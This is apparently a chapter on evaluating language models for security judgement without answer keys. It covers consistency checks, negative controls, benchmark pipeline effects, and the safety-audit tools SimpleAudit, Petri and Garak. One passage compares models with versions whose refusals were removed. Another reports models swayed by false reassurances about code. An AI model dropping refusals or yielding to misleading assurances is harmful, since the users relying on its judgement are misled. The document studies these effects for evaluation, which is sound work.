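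Bommarito also shows four well-known functions. The memory-copying function memcpy got the lowest risk label, perhaps again because of the rule. RtlDecompressBuffer, which unpacks compressed data, was rated high, and VirtualProtect, which changes memory permissions, was rated low. Both ratings are sensible, but the features listed for the two functions are almost identical: both are available to other programs, neither copies memory directly, and they have six and seven blocks of code. The difference in ratings must therefore come mostly from their names or the names of the functions they call. When a function's name is famous, the model may be using knowledge that it lacks for an obscure function.

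The failures are more informative. Among the functions marked critical, the model sometimes named a specific memory error in a function with no recorded operation that copies or writes memory. It also labelled some functions remotely reachable that were more than 40 calls from any entry point. Both conflict with what an expert would expect, and an evaluator could register them as predictions for the next model. To test the ranking itself, an evaluator might predict that functions Microsoft fixes in later updates will have scored higher than unfixed ones of similar size.

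### Risk estimates and expert panels

Some security quantities cannot be looked up, such as the chance that an attacker with AI help succeeds in writing a given kind of malware. To estimate them, organisations often use the Delphi method, in which experts first give separate estimates with written reasons, then revise them after seeing an anonymous summary. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with language models playing different specialists.

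They consider an estimator unreliable if it does poorly on similar questions with known answers, or if its estimates don't improve when it gets relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong.

Where the answers were known, the models estimated how often AI agents succeed on three security benchmarks. The correlation between estimated and actual success rates was 0.91 to 0.98 for the two strongest models. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, the correlation was negative on two of the benchmarks. Most of the improvement from showing the names came from revealing which agent was being tested, so a rule such as "newer models do better" might explain a good part of that improvement. Lorenz and Fritz compared the estimates with simple averages, which did much worse, but a rule based on release dates would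 be harder to beat.

The models also agreed with panels of human experts on most quantities. But models and experts can agree on which risks are larger and still disagree on how large they are. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models and a group of human experts rated 18 scenarios from 0 to 10. Their ratings were correlated, but the experts' were higher on average. A prediction that the models would match the experts would have passed if it was about ranking and failed if it was about the size of the risk, so the registration has to specify which is being predicted.

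### Negative controls and repeated testing

A negative control is a comparison in which a sound judge should find no difference but a judge relying on a shortcut would. For the 200 functions, the evaluator could compare long tables of constants with short ones. Neither is urgent, so a difference in scores would suggest that length is affecting the model's scores.

| Comparison | Sound judge | Judge that follows length |
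|---|---|---|
| Patched and other functions | Patched higher | Patched higher |
| Patched and other functions of similar length | Patched higher | No difference |
| Long and short tables of constants | No difference | Long higher |

Writing out what each explanation predicts shows that the top row can't distinguish between them. The registration for the study of collective truth-finding included a similar table for three rival hypotheses.

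Thomas and colleagues' other task is a negative control. They had models classify 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, as written by a human or an AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified none of them as AI-written when given them one at a time with the basic prompt, but 13 when given them in batches of ten. Without a set of reviews known to be human-written, a researcher might have reported the 13% as a real finding.

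A test can fail to find a difference that exists. With 20 long and 20 short tables, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.50 runs from about 0.32 to 0.68, which is wide enough to include a strong length effect. To narrow it to between 0.45 and 0.55, the evaluator would need about 260 of each, more than the whole program contains, so controls may have to come from other code.

Testing many predictions also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If 20 independent predictions each have a 5% chance of doing so, that chance is 64%. Shaw used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. If five predictions have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, four are below 0.05, but only two pass because the first three limits are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167. Shaw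 compared 66 pairs of set-ups on the simple tasks and 66 on the complex ones, and after correction 10 and 9 differences, respectively, remained significant.

The correction deals only with luck, not with shortcuts such as length.

### Disagreement among the experts

Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners whether test scenarios posed a meaningful security decision, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.059). A prediction based on one practitioner's opinion might test little more than whether the model agrees with that practitioner.

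Experts sometimes disagree only about where to draw the line between secure and insecure. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), two experienced engineers labelled 50 pieces of generated code as secure or not. They agreed on 33, for a kappa of 0.361. One called 30 pieces secure and the other called 17 secure, and the same engineer was more lenient in 15 of their 17 disagreements. That pattern would arise if they ranked the code similarly but set different thresholds. Predictions about which of two groups should score higher avoid much of this problem, since a strict expert and a lenient one can both agree with them.

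Experts may also disagree about the direction of an effect. One reviewer may expect internet-facing functions to be more urgent because attackers can reach them, while another may expect them to be less urgent because many people have already checked them. If the evaluator accepts either result as a success, the prediction can't fail. The evaluator could look for a condition that determines when each view holds, such as how recently the code changed, or register both predictions under the experts' names and count neither as evidence for the model.

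### When a prediction fails

Suppose the matched AUROC for the patched functions is 0.51, which is close to chance. The model may be unable to recognise urgent code. The reviewer may be wrong, perhaps because a security fix makes developers look more carefully and leaves the function safer than its neighbours. Or the grouping may be faulty, because whoever sorted the patches counted code cleanup as security fixes.

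Each explanation needs a different follow-up. To test the grouping, a second expert can check the patch records without seeing the scores. To test the reviewer's observation, evaluators can use past versions of the program to check whether patched functions of a given length needed more fixes later. If both hold up, the fault is most likely in the model.

Published failures have had different causes. When Lorenz and Fritz's models disagreed with a human panel about ransomware, the question had not made clear what the estimators should assume, and a clearer version brought the estimates into agreement. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), analysts preferred a detailed summary of a threat to a sparse one, but an automatic measure of text similarity scored the sparse one higher. The measure was at fault in that case, as the CVE counts probably were in Gu and colleagues' comparison.

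Shaw expected that models better at producing working infrastructure code would also produce less secure code. Across 12 set-ups, the correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.625). With so few set-ups, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.67, so the result does not support the idea, but it does not rule out a fairly strong relation either.

The ransomware case also carries a risk, because a researcher who rewords a question only when the answer disagrees with the experts will end up with agreement even if the model is poor. The evaluator should report the original result as a failure even after finding a good explanation. If the reviewer now says that the observation applies only to functions patched within the past two years, that is a new prediction and needs to be tested on functions the model hasn't scored yet.

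## Changing the input when the right response is known

When an evaluator compares patched functions with others, some unmeasured difference between the groups may explain the result. Comparing a function with an edited copy of itself avoids much of that problem. Suppose that a developer renames the local variables in one of the 200 functions and changes nothing else. Nobody knows the right urgency score for either version, but the two right scores must be equal, because both versions do the same thing when they run. If the model gives the original a 3 and the copy an 8, at least one score is wrong. (Changing the model while the input stays fixed answers a different question.)

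A consistency check tests whether answers to related inputs stand in the relation that correct answers must have. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the scheme formally. Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x. The evaluator needs a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on answers, such that Q holds for the correct answers whenever P holds for the inputs. The model is consistent if, for all inputs,

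P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For renaming, P means "x₂ is x₁ with different variable names" and Q means "the two scores are equal". Q can also be an inequality, such as "the second score is at least as high as the first".

Software testers call this metamorphic testing. They developed it for programs whose individual outputs are hard to judge, as *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) explains.

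A violation proves more than a pass, because when a model gives different yes-or-no verdicts on two equivalent inputs, exactly one is wrong. If that happens for a share v of the pairs, the error rate across both versions is at least v/2 and at most 1 − v/2. So if renaming changes the verdict on 30 of the 200 functions, at least 30 of the 400 answers (7.5%) are wrong. If renaming changes no verdicts, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the two verdicts on each function could both be right or both be wrong.

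### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues wanted a way to find mistakes in models that outperform people, and they started with chess. The program Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns and no castling doesn't change the game, so its rating should stay the same. In a test of 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. A search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

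The language models of the time did much worse at forecasting. This table shows how often they broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
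| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-3.5-turbo also decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the record was worse.

Both models are long out of date, but the method has spread. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reviewed 1,024 papers, identified 191 relations for language tasks, and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three models.

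### Edits for the 200 functions

A bounds check keeps a program within the memory set aside for some data. Removing one can create a serious flaw, so the right score should usually rise.

| Edit | Right response | What could spoil the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Rename local variables | Same score | A name held a real clue, such as a unit of length |
| Swap two independent statements | Same score | One statement changes something the other reads |
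| Delete a comment | Same score | The comment described a check elsewhere in the program |
| Remove the bounds check before a write to memory | Higher score | The caller makes the same check, or the score is already 10 |
| Replace that check with a useless one | Higher score, as if the check were gone | The new check still stops some attacks |
| Apply the verified patch | Lower score | The function has a second flaw |

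A model that gives every function a 5 passes the first three rows and fails the rest, so an evaluator needs both edits that should change the score and edits that shouldn't. A model that rates longer functions as riskier would tend to move its scores the wrong way on the last three rows, because removing a check shortens the function and a patch often lengthens it.

Patches are the easiest edits to find because developers have already made them. In *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026), 14 models chose between the vulnerable and fixed versions of 500 C or C++ functions and 500 Java functions, shown in random order. The models picked the fixed version between 48% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fixes often add a check, so always picking the longer version might also score well.

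Judging each version separately is harder. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) required a model both to identify the real cause in the flawed version and to handle the patched version correctly. Fewer than 30% of responses did both. This test is closer to the task here, because the model scores the 200 functions one at a time.

A high score after a patch isn't always an error. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) examined 240 alerts that models had raised on patched files. About 25% pointed to genuine bugs unrelated to the patch, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 57.5%. If a patch removes one of two flaws, the function is still urgent. The evaluator can expect scores to fall on average, but for an individual function should treat only a clear rise as a violation.

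### Making sure that an edit does only one thing

A model can appear to fail because the edit to its input was faulty. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) found that many apparent failures disappeared after the researchers filtered out edits that were invalid or had changed the right answer. Ready-made editing tools don't remove the problem. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) tried to reuse 39 published code edits that supposedly preserve meaning, but could use only 16. Some failed on unusual code, and others didn't suit the language or the task.

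Lu and colleagues took more care to preserve the flaws. They used 100 programs from Juliet, a collection of short test programs with known flaws, because automatic edits to large real programs could easily have changed the flaw. Two researchers marked the lines that caused each flaw, and the editing software left those lines unchanged. Every edited program had to compile, and the researchers then checked separately that its meaning was unchanged (kappa 0.88). Five of the 100 failed at first and needed revision.

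The edits lowered the average score for correct reasoning across ten models from 53.5 to 26.8 out of 100 with a basic prompt, and from 62.0 to 47.5 when the prompt named the type of weakness. Juliet's comments and function names often reveal the flaw, so the researchers removed those too. An evaluator has to remove such hints from both versions, or part of any drop will come from losing the hints.

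Edits that should change the score need to be tested by running the code as well as compiling it. An input designed to overrun the memory should fail against the original function and succeed once the bounds check is removed. With a patch, the input should succeed before the edit and fail afterwards. A dummy edit, such as a harmless extra check about as long as the patch, is also useful for comparison. If the score falls as far after the dummy edit as after the patch, it probably reflects the presence of a check, regardless of whether the check protects anything.

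Even after a clean edit, a drop in score can have more than one explanation. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of automatic program repair in which larger drops after such edits were associated with signs that the model already knew the code. If a model scores lower on a famous vulnerable function after renaming, it may have recognised the original from its training data.

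### Separating violations from ordinary variation

Some apparent violations come from variation between runs rather than from the edit. Fluri and colleagues asked their forecasting models the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations on reworded questions.

For the 200 functions, the evaluator could score each original twice and each renamed copy once, counting scores of 7 or more as flags. Suppose that the second run on the originals changes 14 verdicts and the run on the renamed copies changes 30:

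| Compared with the first run | Functions |
|---|---|
| Verdict changed in both later runs | 6 |
| Changed only in the repeat | 8 |
| Changed only after renaming | 24 |
| Never changed | 162 |

If renaming had no effect, each of the 32 functions that changed only once would be equally likely to fall in either group. Under that assumption, McNemar's exact test gives a probability of about 0.007 for a split at least as uneven as 8 to 24. Renaming therefore probably matters, and it changed about 16 more verdicts than a repeat did. The average score might not show this, because increases and decreases could cancel out.

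The 30 changed verdicts still prove that the model made 30 errors, whatever caused them. The evaluator needs the repeat only to see how many of the changes to attribute to renaming. If the model gives scores instead of verdicts, the evaluator should also set a tolerance in advance, because a change from 7 to 8 hardly matters.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, used McNemar's test to see whether a description of the programmer affects verdicts on identical code. GPT 5.2 gave different verdicts on 28 of 435 flawed functions, 23 in one direction and 5 in the other, a split that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.001). Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different verdicts on 27, split 12 to 15, which chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.70).

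Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the description affected Claude in two opposite ways that nearly cancelled out. But random variation also changes verdicts in both directions, and two identical runs might differ on 27 of 435 functions. They repeated the experiment three times on part of the data, but used the repeats to estimate the uncertainty in the net change. Counting how many verdicts differed between identical runs would test their explanation better.

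### The words around the code

Alexopoulos and colleagues varied what the prompt said about the code. Six models examined 247 flawed files and 250 patched ones with five different prompts, two suggesting that the code had a flaw, two suggesting that it didn't, and one neutral. The strongest reassurance stated that a specific type of vulnerability was absent. This table shows the share of files that each model flagged:

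| Model | Flawed, neutral | Flawed, reassured | Patched, neutral | Patched, reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

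The first pair of columns shows a large fall, but most of these models could barely tell flawed files from patched ones to begin with. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged both almost equally often. When a model correctly flagged a flawed file, its explanation often named an unrelated problem, in 46% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reassurance mostly made the models less likely to flag any file, whether flawed or patched.

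For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between flawed and patched files widened from 1.7 to 20.6 percentage points. One possible reason is that the reassuring prompt also gave the model a hint about what to look for, because it named a type of vulnerability.

Suggesting that a flaw was present had little effect on most models because they already flagged nearly everything. An evaluator who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the models ignore such suggestions.

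Shahriar and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight models. Their prompts stressed either the harm from missing a flaw or the benefit of recognising safe code. On C and C++ code, the prompts that stressed harm raised the detection rate by an average of 25 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 26.

Some of that shift may be reasonable. A human reviewer who hears that missed flaws cause serious harm should flag more doubtful cases, so a changed yes-or-no decision isn't necessarily a mistake. But the reviewer's estimate of the probability of a flaw should stay the same, so asking the model for that probability would be a fairer test.

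An earlier "safe" verdict from another tool raises a similar difficulty, because it is real evidence if the tool is reliable. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) avoided this by using claims the model could verify in the code. They gave models true or false notes about the same operations in a function. The false notes were either assurances that a missing check was present or alarms that an existing check was missing.

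Compared with true notes, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Liu and Gao then settled on their hypotheses before testing seven new models. False assurances again moved verdicts further than false alarms, by an average of 16 points (95% interval 10 to 24). They warn that the size of this difference depends partly on how often a model flags code to begin with.

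### Adding guidance from consumer agencies

Chai, Sun and Staddon (2026), in *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge*, use instability in a model's answers as a sign that it lacks knowledge of a security topic. The model answers yes or no to whether each consumer complaint describes, for example, an impostor scam, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts. It then answers again with official guidance on the topic added to the prompt. If the answers change a lot, the guidance presumably contained information the model lacked.

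The guidance came from six consumer organisations, including the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the non-profit AARP. Two of them had two texts each on identity theft, so that topic had eight texts and scams had six. For each text, Chai and colleagues calculated kappa between the model's answers with and without that text. A model passed if every kappa was at least 0.85.

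The test needs no labels, but to check whether it works, the researchers labelled 1,357 complaints for impostor scams (187 positive) and 981 for identity theft (427 positive). Three people agreed well on ten shared complaints per topic, then labelled separate batches. They changed 38 scam labels during the experiments. If disagreements with the models prompted those changes, the labels may have become biased towards the models' answers.

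These are the results of the first run, with precision and recall measured without guidance:

| Topic and model | Range of kappa | Precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams: GPT 5.5 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Pass |
| Scams: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87–0.93 | 0.79 | 0.92 | Pass |
| Scams: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77–0.84 | 0.71 | 0.91 | Fail |
| Scams: GPT 4.1 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.60 | 0.94 | Fail |
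| Scams: GPT 5.2 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.52 | 0.96 | Fail |
| Identity theft: GPT 5.5 | 0.74–0.93 | 0.50 | 0.86 | Fail |
| Identity theft: GPT 4.1 | 0.69–0.82 | 0.61 | 0.88 | Fail |
| Identity theft: GPT 5.2 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.57 | 0.90 | Fail |
| Identity theft: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51–0.67 | 0.60 | 0.91 | Fail |
| Identity theft: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46–0.86 | 0.72 | 0.84 | Fail |

A second run gave the same passes and failures. The method looks good on scams, where the two models that passed were the most precise and models with a lower minimum kappa were consistently less precise. Guidance also improved the precision of GPT 5.2 and GPT 4.1, as expected if they lacked knowledge. The CFPB's text raised GPT 5.2's precision from 0.52 to 0.92, although its recall fell from 0.96 to 0.75.

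On identity theft, by contrast, the more stable models tended to be less precise, with a rank correlation of −0.7 between minimum kappa and precision. GPT 5.5 had the highest minimum kappa and the lowest precision. Its figures imply that it flagged about 734 of the 981 complaints, including about two-thirds of those that were not identity theft.

GPT 5.5 failed that run because of only two of the eight texts, which had kappas of 0.74 and 0.84. The 0.74 came from an AARP policy text, the only one to distinguish stealing personal information from using it to commit fraud. If the researchers had happened to leave out those two, GPT 5.5 would have passed with a precision of 0.50.

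Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most precise model on identity theft, but five of the texts lowered its precision from 0.72 to between 0.51 and 0.56. Chai and colleagues say that the texts on this topic are correct but describe the effects of identity theft more clearly than they define it. The model may have failed because it followed unclear guidance, so the drop isn't good evidence that it knew less than the other models.

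Two topics and five models are also very little evidence. Every model failed on identity theft, so that topic has no passing models to compare with failing ones. On scams, two of the five models passed, and they were the two most precise, which would happen by chance one time in ten. A rule that passed the newest model from each company would have done equally well. One of Gemini 3.1 Pro's scam kappas in the second run was exactly 0.85, so it would have failed with a threshold of 0.86.

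The method could still help choose topics for closer study with little effort. If a model changes its answer about a complaint, one of the two answers must be wrong, so an expert can look at those complaints first. For the 200 functions, the evaluator could add guidance on memory errors and examine the functions whose scores change most. The evaluator would need a few expert labels to tell whether the guidance had made the scores better or worse.

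### Consistent and wrong

Forecasting is a better test of whether consistency correlates with accuracy, because the answers eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasters based on eight language models, then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities.

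The best check tested whether a model's probability that two events both happen equalled its probability of the first times its probability of the second given the first. Violations correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. General ability probably explains part of this, but errors on a broad knowledge test predicted forecasting error less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 respectively.

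Other checks were much less useful. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, the correlation between violations and forecasting error was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. This means that on the second set, the news questions, forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be somewhat more accurate. An evaluator who had tried only that check could have ranked the forecasters backwards.

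Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks perfectly.

The same could happen with the urgency scores if an evaluator keeps rewriting the prompt until renaming no longer changes them. The new prompt may simply push most scores towards the middle of the scale. To detect this, the evaluator can set aside some verified patches and removed bounds checks before starting, and use them only once the prompt is final.

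## Separating the model's judgement from the test set-up

Suppose two models score the 200 functions, and the first separates patched functions from the others much better. The first may have better judgement, or the evaluator's program may be misreading the second model's answers. For example, if the second model ends every answer with "out of 10" and the program records the last number it finds, every function scores 10 and the AUROC is 0.5, however good the model's judgement is.

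A score depends on the choice of items, the wording of the prompt, the generation settings, the program that reads the answer, and sometimes a grader. An evaluator can easily attribute a difference in scores to the model when one of these caused it.

### What the pipeline alone can do

For *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), researchers ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They looked for parts of the test procedure that could change a score without any change in the model, and found 15 kinds. Because these benchmarks have answer keys, the researchers could measure the effects. These are some of the largest:

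| Setting | What happened | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | Qwen3.6's output ended at the first line break, before it had answered | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| Length limit | The provider rejected a limit of five tokens, so GPT-5.4 never answered | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Randomness | Primus-Merged, a small security model, often repeated its instructions when the settings allowed no randomness | 17.2% | 57.2% |
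| Reading the answer | The program accepted only a bare letter, and Primus-Merged added explanations | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Unreadable answers | Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and the score ignored the other 998 | 100% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% instead of zero because the program searched the provider's error messages for the letters A to D and occasionally found the right one.

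Most models did not show these extremes. The change in randomness moved the scores of eight of the ten models by three points or less, and the rule for reading answers typically changed a score by 1.3 points. A three-point shift can still decide a close comparison, and it is harder to notice than a capable model scoring zero.

Without labels, an evaluator is less likely to notice even large failures, because a failed request or a refusal recorded as 0 can look like a low score.

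Berriche and colleagues then applied one consistent set of rules to all eight benchmarks. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On SecEval, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.03. People can reasonably disagree with some of the new rules, such as those on partial credit. GPT-5.4, one of the ten models tested, also read and graded the answers. That probably made little difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on 99.6% of the other nine models' answers. But the researchers didn't estimate how much scores vary between repeated runs, and that variation may account for some of the movement.

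Some of these checks take almost no extra work. An evaluator who has stored the models' full answers can apply a different reading rule to the same text, and any change in the score must come from the rule. Changing the prompt or the randomness requires new answers, which also vary for other reasons.

### When another program grades the answer

A score from 0 to 10 needs no grader, but a written report or a conversation does. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) changed only the grader in Garak, an open-source tool that tests whether language models resist attempts to make them misbehave. Garak's own graders mostly look for fixed words or patterns. When a language model graded the same responses, it disagreed with Garak's graders on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

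To estimate which was right, Erez and colleagues checked both against another language model, which matched one person's labels on 93% of 200 responses. Judged against that model, Garak's graders were right 72% of the time in the 22 categories and the first language model was right 89% of the time. Garak's graders did better in four categories, so replacing every grader would have made some results worse.

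They also report that the choice of grader can move a success rate by up to 33 percentage points either way. They derive this range from the share of responses on which two graders disagree. The rate would move that far only if every disagreement went in the same direction, so the usual shift would be smaller.

### Three requirements for a test without labels

Gautam and colleagues propose three requirements for a scoring tool used without labels. Its scores should respond to a known contrast, vary mainly with the model under test, and stay stable across repeated tests.

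Their tool, SimpleAudit, scores the safety of conversations. They designed it for users such as a Norwegian public agency that has to choose a language model although no suitable safety benchmark exists in Norwegian. One model, the auditor, plays a user and questions the model under test, the target, over several turns. A third model, the judge, grades the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for a pass. For N scenarios,

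score = 100 × (sum of the grades) / (4 × N).

A model tested on eight scenarios scores 87.5 if it passes seven and fails one critically. It also scores 87.5 with four grades of 4, four grades of 3 and no critical failures, so SimpleAudit reports the rate of critical failures separately.

The researchers tested the tool on eight Norwegian scenarios, using target models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They tested each target in an ordinary version and a version with its refusals removed. The auditor and judge models had up to 122 billion parameters and were never smaller than the target. The researchers ran every combination ten times.

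#### A known contrast

The AUROC range given earlier, 0.89 to 1.00, covers the 12 combinations that used the two largest auditors and judges. Each figure is based on ten runs per version, so the uncertainty is considerable. The 95% interval for the lowest figure is 0.71 to 1.00. The researchers compared versions only within the same model size, because otherwise a difference in general ability could have looked like a difference in safety.

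Comparing a model with a version whose refusals have been removed is an easy test, because removing refusals changes a model's behaviour far more than switching between two ordinary models usually would. A tool that passes this test may still miss smaller differences.

#### Variation that comes from the target

To find out what drives the scores, Gautam and colleagues used partial eta squared. For each factor (target, auditor or judge), a sum of squares measures how much the scores differ between its levels, after allowing for the other factors. The residual sum of squares measures the variation that no factor explains. Then

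partial eta squared = factor's sum of squares / (factor's sum of squares + residual sum of squares).

The results were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Each has its own denominator, so they add up to 1.05 and can't be read as shares of the total variation. If the residual sum of squares is 100, the formula gives about 107 for the target, 40 for the auditor and 33 for the judge. The target therefore accounts for roughly 38% of the combined sum, the auditor and judge together account for 26%, and the remaining 36% is unexplained. The target is the largest factor, but changing the auditor or judge would still change the scores noticeably.

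Half the targets had no refusals, which could explain the target's lead, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the ordinary versions, which is closer to a real choice between models. The target still came first with 0.86, followed by the auditor with 0.73 and the judge with 0.69, though the intervals for the target and auditor overlapped slightly.

If a strict judge takes ten points off every target, the differences between targets don't change, but if it takes ten points off only one, the ranking may be wrong. The analysis had no separate term for a judge's bias for or against particular targets, so any such bias would have ended up in the unexplained variation.

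#### Stability on repetition

For the ordinary targets, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average. For nine runs the difference was 0.9 points, which the researchers take as evidence that ten runs are enough.

The fall from 8.3 to 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks. The average of nine of the ten runs differs from the ten-run average by exactly a ninth of the distance between the omitted run and the ten-run average. Since 8.3 / 9 ≈ 0.9, any equally noisy tool would have produced the same fall. The useful figure is 8.3. If the runs are independent, it implies that a ten-run average typically lies about 2.8 points from the average of unlimited runs. That applies to each scenario separately, and an average over several scenarios should vary less.

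Ten runs were enough to distinguish some models. On 36 Norwegian scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter version of Borealis scored 43.7 and Gemma 3 of the same size scored 37.6, each with a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 11 points, so Borealis is probably ahead on these scenarios with this auditor and judge. At 1 billion parameters, the difference was 0.8 points, well within the variation between runs.

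### A weak judge and an auditor that was too strong

The 4-billion-parameter judge gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as critical or high in severity. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded the same conversations again.

Gautam and colleagues don't test why the small judge missed so many. The most likely reason is limited ability, since the judge has to follow a multi-turn conversation in Norwegian and recognise harm in an answer that may seem helpful. The reference was GPT-5, not a human expert, so the 44% measures disagreement with a stronger model.

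Checking the ranking could miss this fault. Suppose one target has 10 severe failures and another has 20. A judge that misses 44% of the failures in each would report about 6 and 11. The order would still be right, but both targets would look much safer than they are.

The auditor caused a different problem. When GPT-5 asked the questions, the scores of all the ordinary targets dropped until they were nearly the same. Even replacing the 35-billion-parameter auditor with the 122-billion one lowered the AUROC for the smallest target from 0.97 to 0.89 when the 35-billion-parameter model was the judge. The versions without refusals were already near the bottom of the scale, so harder questions mostly lowered the scores of the ordinary versions towards theirs. An auditor that is very good at finding failures may therefore be a poor choice for comparing models.

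The choice of scenarios also affects the results. The variance analysis used one fixed set of eight scenarios, so it can't measure this effect, but a separate comparison suggests it can be large. Qwen3.5 27B led Gemma 3 27B by 16 points on four Norwegian sets of scenarios and by 62 points on three English sets. The sets also covered different topics, so language may not be the only reason for the difference.

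### The same test applied to Petri

A set of requirements is useful only if some tools fail it. Gautam and colleagues applied theirs to Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic for discovering unexpected behaviour in language models. Petri rates each conversation on 38 dimensions, and three of them gave different results:

| Dimension | Ordinary version against version without refusals | Main source of variation |
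|---|---|---|
| Concerning | AUROC of at least 0.99 | The target |
| Unprompted bizarre behaviour | AUROC of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three target sizes | The target |
| Admirable | Clearly different average ratings | The judge, or no clear leader |

Only "concerning" met all three requirements. "Bizarre behaviour" varied with the target but mostly followed its size, so the second requirement can't replace the first. The stability requirement eliminated none of the 38, not even the thirteen that never registered anything in these tests.

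The researchers set out to show only that at least one dimension passes. Someone who tried all 38 dimensions and kept the best would need to confirm that choice on new conversations. The researchers also say that nobody has yet tried the three requirements on deliberately useless scoring tools, and they acknowledge that meeting all three doesn't establish construct validity.

### What carries over to the 200 functions

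Scoring functions involves no auditor, and the model under test does the judging itself. The requirements still apply, with different parts.

For a known contrast, such as code before and after a verified patch, the evaluator can run the model twice, once normally and once showing it only each function's name and length. If the score falls after the patch no more often in the normal run than in the restricted one, the result gives no evidence that the model analysed the code.

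The prompt replaces the auditor and judge as a source of unwanted variation. Items that are too hard are the equivalent of an auditor that is too strong. If every flaw in the test is too subtle for any model to find, a good model and a poor one will get the same result.

### Why more runs can't replace more prompts

Repeating one prompt many times gives a precise answer for that prompt only. Suppose that the true differences between functions produce a variance of 4 in the scores. Each prompt also favours some functions over others, which adds a variance of 1, and random variation between runs adds another 1. With P prompts and R runs of each,

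error variance = 1 / P + 1 / (P × R)

reliability = 4 / (4 + error variance).

| Prompts | Runs of each | Calls per function | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.80 |

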